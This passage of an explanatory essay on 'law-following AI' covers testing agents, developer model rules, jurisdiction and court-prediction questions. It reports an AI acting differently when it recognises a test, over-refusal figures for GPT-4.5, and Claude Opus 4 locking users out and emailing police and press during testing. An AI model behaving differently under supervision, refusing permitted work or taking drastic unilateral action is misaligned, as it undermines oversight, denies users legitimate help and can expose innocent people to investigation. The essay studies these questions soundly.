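These tests measure agents' carelessness more than their willingness to obey a criminal. Whether an agent respects copyright when choosing a photograph for a website may not predict whether it would refuse to help with a murder. To test the henchman problem directly, researchers would have to order agents to commit serious crimes in a realistic simulation and count the refusals.

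Even that might not settle the matter, because models sometimes recognise a safety test, as Kolt and colleagues note. An agent could obey the law during a test and stop once supervision weakened. Hernandez Delgado sees this as a bigger obstacle to law-following AI than the legal theory. It is a particular problem for a rule that allows government to use an agent once it has passed a test.

### What developers tell their models

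Developers already ask their models to respect the law. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from "producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions". Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude took a softer approach, which favoured the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity" during training. Anthropic replaced it in January 2026 with a longer document that lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh.

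A flat rule to obey the law is easier to test and leaves the owner less room to argue. A model that weighs the law against other considerations can ignore a petty law in an emergency, but a persuasive owner could also talk it into breaking the law in other cases. O'Keefe and colleagues take the companies' rules as a sign that law-following AI is commercially possible, though they find it unclear how well the models comply.

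### Whose law, and who decides?

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

When an agent works across borders, somebody has to choose which country's law it follows. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. Users are a poor choice, because someone planning fraud would pick the country with the weakest fraud laws. The problem is smaller if agents have to follow only core criminal law, since murder, theft and fraud are crimes nearly everywhere.

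Even within one country, lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide, which would leave the final word with human judges. The agent would have to ignore some ways of influencing the result, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because they don't make an act legal.

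Predicting how courts would rule works badly where cases seldom reach court, as with many of the rules that bind a president. American presidents can also issue legal interpretations that the rest of the executive branch must follow, so a president who wanted AI agents to carry out an illegal order could first declare it legal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse anyway. This is a serious gap, since they care most about abuses of government power.

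Judges could gain too much power as well. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. One proposal is to send such disputes first to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

An agent could also be too strict. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests but answered only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. Accountants often claim tax deductions that the authorities might dispute, and an agent that refused to would be a worse accountant. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take legal risks, partly because some disobedience helps the law to develop.

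Under their proposal, agents would have to avoid breaking the law themselves but would not have to police their owners. Developers would need to train the first behavior without encouraging the second. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would often lock users out of systems or email the police and the press when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing and told it to take initiative. A mistaken report can put an innocent person under investigation.
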